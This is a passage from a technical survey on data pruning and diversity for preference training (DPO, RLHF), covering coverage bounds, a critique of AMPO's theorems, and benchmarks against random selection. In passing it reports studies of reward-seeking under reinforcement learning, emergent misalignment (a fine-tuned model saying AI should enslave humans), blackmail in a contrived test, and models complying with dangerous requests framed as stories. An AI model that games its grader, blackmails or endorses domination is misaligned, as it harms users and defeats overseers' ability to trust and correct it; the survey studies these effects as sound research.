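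### What the average hides

Even if DPO works as intended on the 100 pairs, with no displacement, the average loss is a poor guide to the refusals because they account for only 2% of the average.

Suppose one trained model has a loss of 0.05 on every pair. A second has a loss of 0.03 on tone and code but has learned nothing about refusals, which make up about 2% of the pairs and where its loss is still 0.69. The second model's average loss is 0.043, so a developer who chooses the model with the lower average would choose the second.

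The developer can infer from the average alone that the loss on refusals is below 0.1 only if the average is below 0.002. An average that low requires a lead of more than six points on a typical pair. The average can't get that low if even a few of the tone labels are a matter of taste, because no model can have a low expected loss on those pairs. For a group that makes up one pair in 10,000, the same inference requires an average below 0.00001.

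A multiplicative coreset guarantee does not solve this. It stops the subset from giving the group less weight than the pool does, but the pool's average already gives the group a weight of 2%. A developer can measure the loss separately on each known group, but not on behaviours that nobody thought to list.

### Narrow data and broad changes in conduct

Training can also change a model's behaviour on prompts unlike those in the pool. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. On a selection of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

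In one control experiment, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. A selection method that compares only the responses would treat the original and control datasets as identical, and a model could reach a low loss on either.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset to find a solution that kept the low loss without the bad conduct. None of the strong runs behaved better on broad questions while reaching a similar or lower training loss. They also found that the models' internal responses to the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

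These results partly support pruning. If the data and the starting model largely determine the model's broad conduct, a subset that closely matches the full data should lead to similar conduct. But that conduct can't be predicted from the training loss alone. It depends partly on the starting model, which a measure of the subset's diversity reflects only if it uses that model's embeddings or gradients.

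Removing examples may not remove the behaviour they seem to cause. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They examined three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini and traced two of them, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, largely to the teacher model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with a different teacher's removed these two traits, but dropping the same prompts did not.

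Data pruning can only drop examples. If the remaining pairs still carry the trait, a subset spread across every topic in the pool will carry it too. Both this study and the work on emergent misalignment used example responses rather than preference pairs, so such effects may differ in size in DPO. A preference pair also contains a rejected response, which can discourage a trait if the two responses differ in it.

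### Varied labels and uniform responses

It is natural to expect that training on varied preferences will produce a model with varied responses. When people disagree about the same prompt, the standard objectives do the opposite. Slocum and colleagues prove that if a share p of people prefer one of two responses, the best policy under RLHF or DPO gives each response a probability proportional to

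(its probability under the reference) × (its share of the preferences)^(1/β).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people's preferences between two responses split p to 1 − p, the reward gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(gap/β). If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, β = 0.1 and the split is 80 to 20, the odds become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the policy gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time.

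The same formula applies to the 70 beginners and 30 experts who disagreed about two explanations. A representative subset keeps the experts' share of the labels at 30%, but the best policy gives the technical explanation only about once in 4,800 responses. Keeping the experts' labels therefore barely helps them unless the prompt shows that the user is an expert.

When opinion is nearly balanced, small changes in the subset's composition have a large effect on the trained model. At β = 0.1, a response with 45% of the labels gets a probability of 12%, and one with 55% gets 88%. Suppose 55% of the labels in a large pool favour one response and 45% favour the other. A random sample of 100 labels would favour the second response about 13% of the time, and training to the optimum would then reverse the model's usual answer. A spread-out selection that deliberately included equal numbers of labels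 for each response would leave their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model.

Slocum and colleagues propose changing the objective instead of the data. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into one setting for how varied the responses are and another for how close they stay to the reference. At one value of the first setting, the responses match the population's preferences, apart from the influence of the reference. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a model trained this way and allowed 128 attempts did 10% better than one trained with ordinary DPO. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

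Amplifying the majority's preference can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues used Anthropic data in which raters disagree about 37% of the time, and they cite work that attributes much of this to random error. If most people recognise a correct answer and a few misread it, a developer wants the majority's answer every time. As with the filters for conflicting pairs, the benefit depends on whether the disagreement is noise.

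Even the ranking of two responses can be impossible to recover from pooled labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least two types of user, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer response A by three points and 40% prefer response B by six. The average reward favours B by 0.6 points, but under the Bradley–Terry model both groups almost always choose the response they prefer, so A wins 57% of the labels. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.29 points would produce the same 57%. The correct rankings are opposite, so a model that fits the labels perfectly must rank the responses wrongly in one of the two cases.

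### Variety in reinforcement learning

More varied training may not make a model safer in general, even though it leaves less room to learn a narrow trick. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

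As a simplified example, suppose a developer runs 1,000 training episodes, divided evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced up to 100 times if there are ten environments, but only once if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking can be reinforced in every episode in both cases, so greater variety favours it over such tricks. A real interest in doing the task well is also a general strategy, and this argument alone does not establish which of the two will win.

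*Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which even an initially very rare reward-seeking tendency could dominate after training if the environments were diverse enough.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning can increase it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared stages of training, not levels of variety, so neither tests the prediction about diverse environments.

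That prediction concerns the environments in which a model acts and receives rewards, not preference pairs. In DPO on a fixed dataset, the model produces no responses during training and no grader scores them, so a strategy for pleasing the grader can't be rewarded. The prediction therefore doesn't show that a spread-out subset of preference pairs makes a model seek reward. It only removes the general argument that variety makes training safer whatever the method.

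### The claim that pruning actually makes

Advocates of pruning can reply that most of these failures come from preference training rather than data selection. Pruning is meant to match the results of training on the full pool with less data, so they can argue that it isn't at fault for failures that full-pool training would also produce.

This reply is right in the exact case, where the subset's loss equals the pool's at every parameter setting. The gradients are then equal too, so gradient descent on the whole subset follows the same path as gradient descent on the whole pool and produces an identical model. The two models behave the same even on prompts that neither dataset contains. If training on the pool produces a model that refuses dangerous requests, so does training on the subset.

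Training on the full pool also often works. In the UltraFeedback experiments by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, for example, it doubled the model's win rate. A team that has already tested a model trained on its full pool and wants to repeat the run cheaply may only need the new model to closely match the tested one.

Real subsets, however, match the pool only approximately, and models with similar average losses can behave very differently. The two models with losses of 0.050 and 0.043 differ by only 0.007, but only one of them has learned to refuse. A coreset can rule this out only if its error is small compared with what the rarest group that matters contributes to the average loss. Otherwise, the developer has to check that group separately.

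Matching the full pool may also be the wrong goal. Training on 5% of the refusal data preserved a behaviour that training on all of it damaged, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues got a higher win rate from a selected 30% of UltraFeedback than from all of it. In both cases, a method that matched the full pool would have produced a worse model than the subset did.

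## Guarantees about the trained policy and the responses the data must cover

The regret limit of 2C·ε is useful only if the policy's responses appear often enough in the data. Most guarantees in offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a fixed dataset, have a similar requirement, called density-ratio coverage. These guarantees limit how much reward the trained policy loses, which is more closely related to its behaviour than a subset's score or training loss. However, a diverse subset may not meet the coverage requirement.

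### What density-ratio coverage requires

Let μ(y | x) be the probability that a response to prompt x in the data is y. The data cover a policy π with coefficient C if

π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y.

If the policy sometimes gives a response that the data never contain, C is infinite.

Theorems differ in which policies the data must cover. Some require only single-policy coverage, which means covering the policy the guarantee compares against, usually the best one. Others require global coverage, which means covering every policy that training could produce. In the earlier example of a dangerous request, 90% of the responses were refusals and 0.1% were compliance written as a story. The best policy always refuses, so its coefficient is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A policy that always writes the story has a coefficient of 1,000. Deleting the stories from the data would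 barely change the first coefficient but would make the second infinite.

Developers can rarely calculate C for a public dataset. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback. Some of those models, such as GPT-4, are proprietary, so outsiders cannot look up the probabilities.

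### A bound for linear rewards

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a bound that needs only single-policy coverage. They assume a linear reward θ·φ(x, y) with known features, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and upper limits L and B on the lengths of φ and θ.

Their method estimates θ by maximum likelihood and draws a confidence region around the estimate. It then picks the policy with the highest average reward under the least favourable θ in that region. This approach, called pessimism, marks down responses about which the data contain little information. If the pairs span all the features, the shortfall in average reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

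c · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

Here c is an unspecified constant, n is the number of pairs, d is the number of features, and Σ is the average of z zᵀ over the pairs. The vector u is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, minus any fixed reference vector. The number γ is 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), which is about 0.045 when LB is 3.

The first square root bounds the estimation error. With 1,000 features, 100,000 pairs and LB = 3, it is about 2.2, while rewards range from −3 to 3. The second square root measures coverage, and it is large if the best policy's responses depend on features that the pairs seldom compare. Requiring it to be small is weaker than limiting the density ratio, because the exact responses need not appear in the data.

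Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on coverage, d and n by more than a constant factor. They show that pessimism is necessary by constructing a problem with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels there are. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This method is hard to apply directly to a neural network, but they suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model plays a similar role.

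### Why DPO needs wider coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare DPO with classical RLHF when both use the same fixed set of labels. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, while RLHF needs the data to cover only policies within a limited Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the reference policy.

Their counterexample has three possible responses, but the data and the reference policy include only two of them. Suppose β is 0.1 and the implicit rewards of those two responses are both 0.01 too low. Each response then has e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its correct probability, and the third response gets the remaining 10%. If both implicit rewards were 0.1 too low, the third response would get 63%. Neither error changes the difference between the two implicit rewards, so the DPO loss stays the same.

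Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimizes the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor below one and distribute the freed probability over absent responses in any way, and the new policy will also minimize the loss.

In the counterexample, the KL divergence is infinite because the reference never produces the third response. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but the coefficient can be enormous. If a response has a log-probability of −50 under the reference, a policy that always produces it has a coefficient of about 5 × 10²¹.

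RLHF avoids the problem because developers can limit the reward model's output and calculate the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If learned rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL divergence cannot exceed 20. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even this bound allows very large density ratios, so the theoretical advantage may be small in practice.

They also tested a hybrid method that adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from unlabelled responses generated by the model being trained. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summarization, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49, with no extra preference pairs.

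Barla and colleagues bring pessimism to DPO. They train several models on separate parts of the data and combine them so that a response is likely only if all the models find it likely. They prove a bound with single-policy coverage, proportional to

√(C · e^R · |X| · |A|² / n),

where R is the largest possible reward, |X| the number of prompts and |A| the number of possible responses. The proof treats every response as unrelated to every other. Even with 10 prompts, 100 possible responses and R = 3, the factors other than C and n multiply to about two million, so n would have to be larger than that.

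Their experiments are more encouraging. The win rate of ordinary DPO rose for a few epochs and then fell, while the combined models' win rate levelled off. For two of the models, splitting the data into too many parts lowered the win rate, because each part was smaller. Pruning the data first would leave even less to split.

### Responses that no pair contains

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, and Kim, Bai and colleagues both state a theorem that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response absent from the data. This can't be exactly right, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 10%, the rejected one 50%, and all absent responses together 40%. If a step multiplies the chosen response's probability by e and divides the rejected one's by e, rescaling the total to one raises the absent responses'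 share to 47%.

If responses share no features, the loss contains no information about which responses missing from the data are good or bad. Song and colleagues simulated DPO on 500 unrelated responses, with preference pairs that covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, whose rewards could be arbitrarily bad.

Features shared between responses can help training improve the policy on responses the data doesn't cover. In another simulation by Song and colleagues, 100 responses shared 16 features and the pairs covered 50 of the responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, even though none of the pairs included it. With a real language model, Kim, Bai and colleagues found that one DPO step on a single pair also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. But learning from shared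 features can also raise the probability of an unwanted response. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

Even for responses in the data, their balance matters as well as their presence. Pan and colleagues prove that if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · (share of y among chosen responses / share of y among rejected responses)^(1/β).

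At β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gets a factor of 1,024, so a selection method that changes this ratio slightly can greatly change the trained policy.

### Near the data but not in it

Suppose an embedding places plain compliance and compliance written as a story 0.2 apart, because they contain the same instructions, and places refusals far from both. A subset with one refusal and one plain compliance has good geometric coverage, because it includes a response from each cluster and every response is within 0.2 of one in the subset.

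Yet the subset contains no stories, and the trained policy in the earlier example with β = 0.1 wrote one 96% of the time, so its coefficient C on this subset is infinite. A guarantee based on distance would also have to limit how fast the reward model's error changes, and the k-center bound depends on the same kind of smoothness. In the example, the error was 0 for plain compliance and 2 for the story, a change of 10 per unit of distance.

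Density-ratio coverage also depends on how often similar responses appear in the data, while geometric coverage needs only one nearby example. A single label favours the wrong response 27% of the time when the true reward gap is one point. Density-ratio coverage does not require examples near a garbled response that no relevant policy would give, but the k-center method would select that response because it is an outlier.

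### Selection cannot add support

A subset can contain a larger share of some response than the pool does, which makes C smaller. But bounds like that of Barla and colleagues depend on C/n, and selection never improves that. If n(y) of the n responses to a prompt are y, then

C/n = max over y of π(y | x) / n(y).

Selecting a subset cannot increase n(y). Suppose the pool has 1,000 responses to a dangerous request, and only one is a story. For a policy that always writes that story, C is 1,000 and C/n is 1. In a subset of ten that includes the story, C falls to 10, but C/n is still 1. If the subset leaves out the story, C and C/n are both infinite.

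The same is true of the bound by Zhu and colleagues. The number of pairs and the coverage term combine into √(uᵀH⁻¹u), where H is the sum of z zᵀ over the selected pairs. Dropping a pair removes its term from H, so this number stays the same or rises. The table applies this expression to the 100 pairs, with one feature per group and prompts in the pool's proportions. The last column counts only dangerous requests.

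| Training pairs (tone, code, refusal) | All prompts | Dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool (90, 8, 2) | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Best ten for all prompts (8, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Spread-out ten (4, 4, 2) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Representative ten (9, 1, 0) | infinite | infinite |

The spread-out ten contains both refusal pairs, so it is as good as the pool for dangerous requests, but no subset is better than the pool. The argument assumes that the labels are valid draws from the Bradley–Terry model. If some labels are mistakes, removing them can help, for reasons unrelated to coverage. The bound also requires that the selection not depend on the labels.

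*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound that leads to a similar conclusion. For policies with linear features, any method that learns from pairs sampled from the starting model needs, in the worst case, on the order of C/ε² labels to reach an error of ε, where C is a coverage coefficient based on how much the features vary. Pruning those pairs before training is one such method, so the bound applies to it too.

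This limit doesn't apply if the model writes new response pairs after each round of DPO and someone labels them, because coverage then improves from round to round. The number of labels needed is on the order of R²/ε² or C·log(R/ε), whichever is larger, where R bounds the size of the policy's parameters. Ignoring constants, C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1 give about 3,900 labels, compared with 100,000 for the fixed data.

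Kim, Yun and colleagues also use optimal design to remove C from the count. Half of the responses come from the current policy and half from a design computed in advance, and two rounds are enough. This is a good use of diversity, but pruning cannot do the same because the design chooses which responses to generate.

### Choosing varied responses to penalize

*AMPO* also starts with responses generated by the model, 32 per prompt, which a reward model scores. It then trains the model to favour the highest-scoring response over k others, called negatives. Its theory concerns how to choose the negatives.

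The variant called Opt-Select picks the set S of k negatives that minimizes

Cost(S) = Σᵢ exp(r̄ − rᵢ) · min { Aᵢⱼ : j in S },

where rᵢ is the reward of response i, r̄ the average reward and Aᵢⱼ the distance between the embeddings of i and j. This is geometric coverage with more weight on bad responses. The theory has three main assumptions:

- A1: if training reduces the probability of response j to zero, the probability of response i is at most L·Aᵢⱼ, for some constant L.
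- A2: this limit does not apply to the response with the highest reward.
- A3: the sampled responses are the only possible ones.

A3 removes the coverage problem by assumption, because the policy cannot give a response that is missing from the sample.

### An optimality theorem that every choice satisfies

Theorem 6.1 states that the set with the lowest cost also maximizes the expected reward among policies that obey these limits. But A2 allows a policy that gives the top response a probability of 1 and every other response a probability of 0. This policy satisfies A1 for any set of negatives. Its expected reward is that of the top response, which is the highest possible, so every set of negatives is optimal.

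According to the paper's own proof in Appendix B, the policy can always put almost all its probability on the top response. The proof also contains the converse claim, that any set achieving the highest expected reward must minimize the cost. This is false, because every set achieves that reward and most do not minimize the cost.

A worst-case version of the theorem would distinguish between sets. It would ask for the lowest expected reward among policies that obey the limits, and choose the negatives that make this as high as possible. If the limits on all responses other than the top one add up to no more than 1, the worst-case loss is

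L · Σᵢ (r_top − rᵢ) · min { Aᵢⱼ : j in S }.

The weights differ from those in Opt-Select's objective, and this can change which negative is chosen. Suppose a prompt has one top response with reward 1, three good responses with reward 0.9 and identical embeddings, and one bad response with reward 0. The top response, the good group and the bad response are all at distance 1 from each other, and the method may pick one negative.

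Ignoring terms and factors that are the same for both choices, the quantity Opt-Select minimizes is 1 if it penalizes a good response, because the bad one remains uncovered, and 3·e^(−0.9), or about 1.22, if it penalizes the bad response. Opt-Select therefore penalizes a good response. With L = 0.25, the bad response can then keep a probability of 25%, so the worst-case expected reward is 0.75. Penalizing the bad response would raise the worst-case expected reward to 0.925.

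### Neighbours of opposite quality

Under A1, penalizing a response also suppresses its neighbours, which is useful only if they are bad too. The embeddings of the earlier sentences "I can give you those instructions" and "I can't give you those instructions" were 0.32 apart. If the first has probability zero and the model should give the second 90% of the time, L must be at least 2.8. But at L = 2.8, A1 doesn't limit responses more than 0.36 away from a penalized one. Unrelated embeddings of length 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, so penalizing a response would suppress only its close neighbours. With a smaller L, A1 would prevent the model from giving the good refusal 90% of the time. A2 would exempt the refusal only if it were the single highest-scoring response.

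The experiment by Kim, Bai and colleagues gives some support to the idea that changes in probability spread to similar responses. But A1 is a strict limit for every neighbour, and no experiment in *AMPO* tests it.

### The search and cluster theorems

Finding the set that exactly minimizes the objective can take too long, so Opt-Select may instead start with a random set and swap one negative at a time until no swap lowers the objective. Theorem 6.2 states that the resulting value is at most five times the minimum. This bound is known for this kind of search, but the proof in *AMPO* has a gap. It assumes that the distance between the removed and added negatives is at most the minimum objective value, which fails if the responses form two tight, distant clusters, where that minimum is nearly zero.

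A factor of five is also a loose bound. If the best set has a weighted average distance of 0.3, the guarantee allows a selected set with a distance of 1.5, which is more than the typical distance between unrelated embeddings. And the factor does not apply to the reward, because this distance does not determine the best expected reward.

The cluster variant divides the responses into k clusters and penalizes the lowest-scoring response in each. Theorem 6.3 assumes that no cluster is wider than d_max, so under A1 no response in a cluster, apart from the top one, can have a probability above L·d_max. It then states that, for most new sets of responses and given enough samples, the resulting policy's expected reward is within a factor of 1 ± ε of that for the best set of k negatives. The proof is only a sketch and does not give the number of samples needed. The paper acknowledges that the assumption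 about cluster width may be too strict in practice. Because the top response is exempt from the probability limit, the best policy has the same expected reward for every set of negatives, so this theorem is empty too.

### AMPO's results

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and prompts from UltraFeedback. The baseline trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt.

| Negatives | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
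|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| Lowest-scoring one (best-versus-worst) | 47.6% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Lowest-scoring k | 50.8% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Lowest-scoring in each cluster | 52.4% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

Opt-Select, the variant with the optimality theorem, is not the best on any of the three tests, and on MT-Bench it does worse than taking the lowest-scoring responses. On AlpacaEval 2, taking the lowest-scoring k responses, which ignores coverage, achieves about two thirds of the cluster variant's gain over the baseline. The remaining 1.6 points are hard to distinguish from chance, since a win rate on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The 4.1-point gain on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, is better evidence that varied negatives help. None of the variants picks negatives at random,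 so the results do not show how much of the benefit requires clustering.

It is somewhat surprising that the choice of negatives mattered, because Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses consistently improved DPO, while changing the rejected ones had little effect. *AMPO*'s result may differ because it trains against several negatives at once. All its variants use the response that the reward model scores highest as the chosen one. If the model writes a story once in a thousand responses, about 3% of dangerous requests will have at least one story among their 32 samples. A reward model that overrates stories would make a story the chosen response each time, whichever negatives the method selects.

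## How diversity-based selection compares with random selection in data pruning

*AMPO* did not test randomly chosen negatives, but many studies outside preference training compare selection methods with random selection, in image classification, pretraining and supervised instruction fine-tuning. Their results help answer whether a method with a guarantee trains a better model than random selection does, and whether a subset with a better score leads to a better model.

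### Image classification

Early work on pruning image datasets mostly ranked images by difficulty. Sorscher and colleagues reported in 2022 that pruning could make error fall faster than the usual power law as the amount of data grows, but that keeping the hardest images can hurt performance when the subset is small. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022), Zheng, Liu and colleagues also found that keeping only difficult images fails badly when few images are kept, which they attributed to poor coverage of the data. Their method sorts images into bins by difficulty and draws at random from the bins.

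A comparison of 12 selection methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet using DeepCore, a software library from the same year, found that random selection was a strong baseline. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, found nine errors in DeepCore's code. One affected herding, a method that adds images one at a time to keep the subset's average embedding close to the pool's. A reversed sign made the code pick the image farthest from the target instead of the nearest. Correcting this raised accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% when training on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Another error dropped the weights from CRAIG's subsets, and the coreset guarantee doesn't hold without them.

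Liu and Han reran 11 methods with the corrected code. The table gives average ranks (1 is best) on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, for subsets of 10%, 30% and 50%. Graph cut is a submodular score that rewards similarity to the pool and penalizes similarity within the subset. GradMatch is a gradient-matching method.

| Method | ResNet-18, 200 epochs | ResNet-18, 50 epochs | ViT-Tiny, 300 epochs |
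|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Random | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Graph cut | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| k-center | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| GradMatch | 9.6 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| CRAIG | 10.6 | 10.7 | 6.9 |

The last four methods come from the families with guarantees. Three of them ranked below random selection in every setting, and the fourth, graph cut, ranked slightly above it in two settings. Herding, which aims for a representative subset rather than a spread-out one, did much better. The test puts CRAIG at a disadvantage because Liu and Han selected a subset only once, while CRAIG's designers select a new one every few epochs when they train deep networks.

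### Counting the time spent on selection

Another fair way to compare the methods is to give each the same computing time instead of the same number of images. On Tiny ImageNet, herding beat random selection by 3.9 points when both used a tenth of the data. Random selection would have matched herding's result with about 14% of the data, and the time herding spent choosing images would have been enough to train on 30%.

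Liu and Han then let each method use its best tested combination of subset size and training length within 16 time budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The best option was always random selection, a fresh random subset in every epoch, or the full dataset with fewer epochs, even though they counted no selection time for CRAIG, GradMatch and graph cut. Choosing a smaller subset barely reduces selection time, because at least 95% of herding's selection time goes into processing the whole dataset. A team can spread that time over many training runs by reusing one subset, but this only helps if the subset produces a more accurate model than a random one of the same size.

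### Instruction data

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, compared selection methods on two large pools of instruction data: OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million dialogues between people and ChatGPT. They used each of six methods to select 10,000 examples from each pool, and repeated random selection five times. They then fine-tuned two models on each subset and tested them on reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

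Two of the six methods select for variety. DiverseEvol uses the k-center criterion and updates its embeddings as the model trains. ZIP selects examples that compress poorly together, since repetitive text compresses well. The table gives average test scores.

| Pool and model | Random, mean (range) | DiverseEvol | ZIP | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 58.1 (57.0–59.3) | 59.6 | 58.8 | 59.7 |
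| OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | 53.0 (51.6–54.0) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 59.2 (58.5–59.6) | 59.7 | 60.5 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama-3-8B | 53.4 (52.8–54.4) | 52.1 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

Xia, Yu and colleagues conclude that no method consistently beats random selection by more than a point, and their significance tests found no improvement. But the tests compared scores across different tasks, and one model's scores range from about 35 to over 80, so the tests could hardly detect an improvement of a point or two.

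The individual results are slightly more favorable to diversity-based selection. DiverseEvol and ZIP beat the best of the five random runs in four of eight comparisons and scored below the worst in one. A method no better than random would beat all five runs about one time in six. The four methods that rank examples by quality beat the best random run in one of 16 comparisons and scored below the worst in nine.

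These results provide little evidence about the k-center guarantee. The original DiverseEvol code stores every pairwise distance, which would take more than a terabyte of memory for a million examples, so Xia, Yu and colleagues changed it to pick all the examples for each round at once. The guarantee of a radius at most twice the smallest possible requires updating the distances after every pick. Without the updates, the method can select several near-copies of one outlier. The standard algorithm only needs to store each example's distance to its nearest selected example, so a test that keeps the updates may be feasible. Xia, Yu and colleagues also dropped a submodular method because of its memory use.

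In a further experiment on OpenHermes, clustering the pool and taking the highest-quality examples from each cluster improved six of eight average scores over selection by quality alone, by up to 4.9 points. This recovered much of the performance that quality-based selection had lost relative to random selection, but none of the eight scores reached the mean of the random runs.

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2025) tested four selection strategies on smaller pools, of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. Across more than 60 configurations, each selecting up to 10,000 examples to train LLaMA-7B, no strategy consistently beat random selection. On the Dolly pool, one strategy was the best of the four when it selected 5,000 examples and the worst when it selected 10,000. Results also varied by test. Random selection did worst on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, but was competitive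 on an average of seven tasks.

DEITA is a partial exception. It adds an example only if its embedding differs enough from those already selected. On AlpacaEval, DEITA beat random selection on all four pools, though its lead shrank as the number of selected examples grew from 5,000 to 10,000. The original DEITA also rates each example's complexity and quality, so diversity may not explain the whole lead. For three of the pools, selecting with DEITA took about twice as much compute as fine-tuning on the entire pool.

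Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets from the examples that no strategy had selected. These subsets did worse than the others in most tests. The strategies therefore find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample contains enough of them to perform competitively.

### Whether a better score predicts a better model

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) suggest in *Rethinking Data Selection* that random selection performs well because it matches the pool better than other methods do. They clustered the pool using embeddings from the model they were about to train, then compared the clusters' shares of the subset with their shares of the pool using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the shares agree. They selected between 1% and 75% of three question-answering datasets, either at random or by one of five difficulty scores, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

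Models trained on subsets with a larger mismatch were less accurate. The rank correlation between mismatch and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90 across the six combinations of model and dataset. Random selection always had the smallest mismatch, and models trained on randomly selected subsets were often at least as accurate as those trained on subsets chosen by difficulty scores.

However, each correlation combines subsets of all sizes. A subset containing 75% of the pool is bound to resemble the pool more closely than one containing 1%, and it usually trains a better model too. Size alone would therefore produce a negative correlation, even if all the selection methods were equally good. Correlations at a single subset size would be better evidence. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation.

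Their "coverage" score actually measures how representative a subset is. In the 100-pair example, with the three groups as clusters, the mismatch is 0.007 for the representative ten and 0.15 for the spread-out ten. The representative ten score about 20 times better, even though they contain no refusals.

Evidence from pretraining is different because *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) optimized a diversity score directly. The score is the gradient measure of Jung and colleagues, which roughly counts the independent directions that the examples' gradients cover. Spokes gives every document a weight, adjusts the weights to raise the score, and keeps the documents with the largest weights. A second version also includes a rating of each document's quality. Lee and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from two web-text collections, DCLM and FineWeb. The table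 gives average scores on ten tests.

| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Highest quality | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Diversity and quality | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Compared with random selection, optimizing diversity alone raised the diversity score of an average training batch from 315 to 520, but raised test scores by only 0.4 and 0.5 points. Optimizing both diversity and quality produced larger gains of 1.5 and 1.4 points, despite a lower diversity score of 425. Jung and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between this diversity score and performance, which is compatible with such small gains because a rank correlation does not measure their size.

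Even the small gains from diversity alone are uncertain, because Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs and scores on individual tests changed much more than the average. On FineWeb, selecting for diversity alone gained 6.9 points on a test of everyday knowledge and lost 6.6 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) kept the subset size fixed, which avoids the problem with Pandia and colleagues' correlations. Their methods start from a few examples of the target task, called queries, and select training data close to them. The team sorted the pool into ten levels of distance from the queries and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each level.

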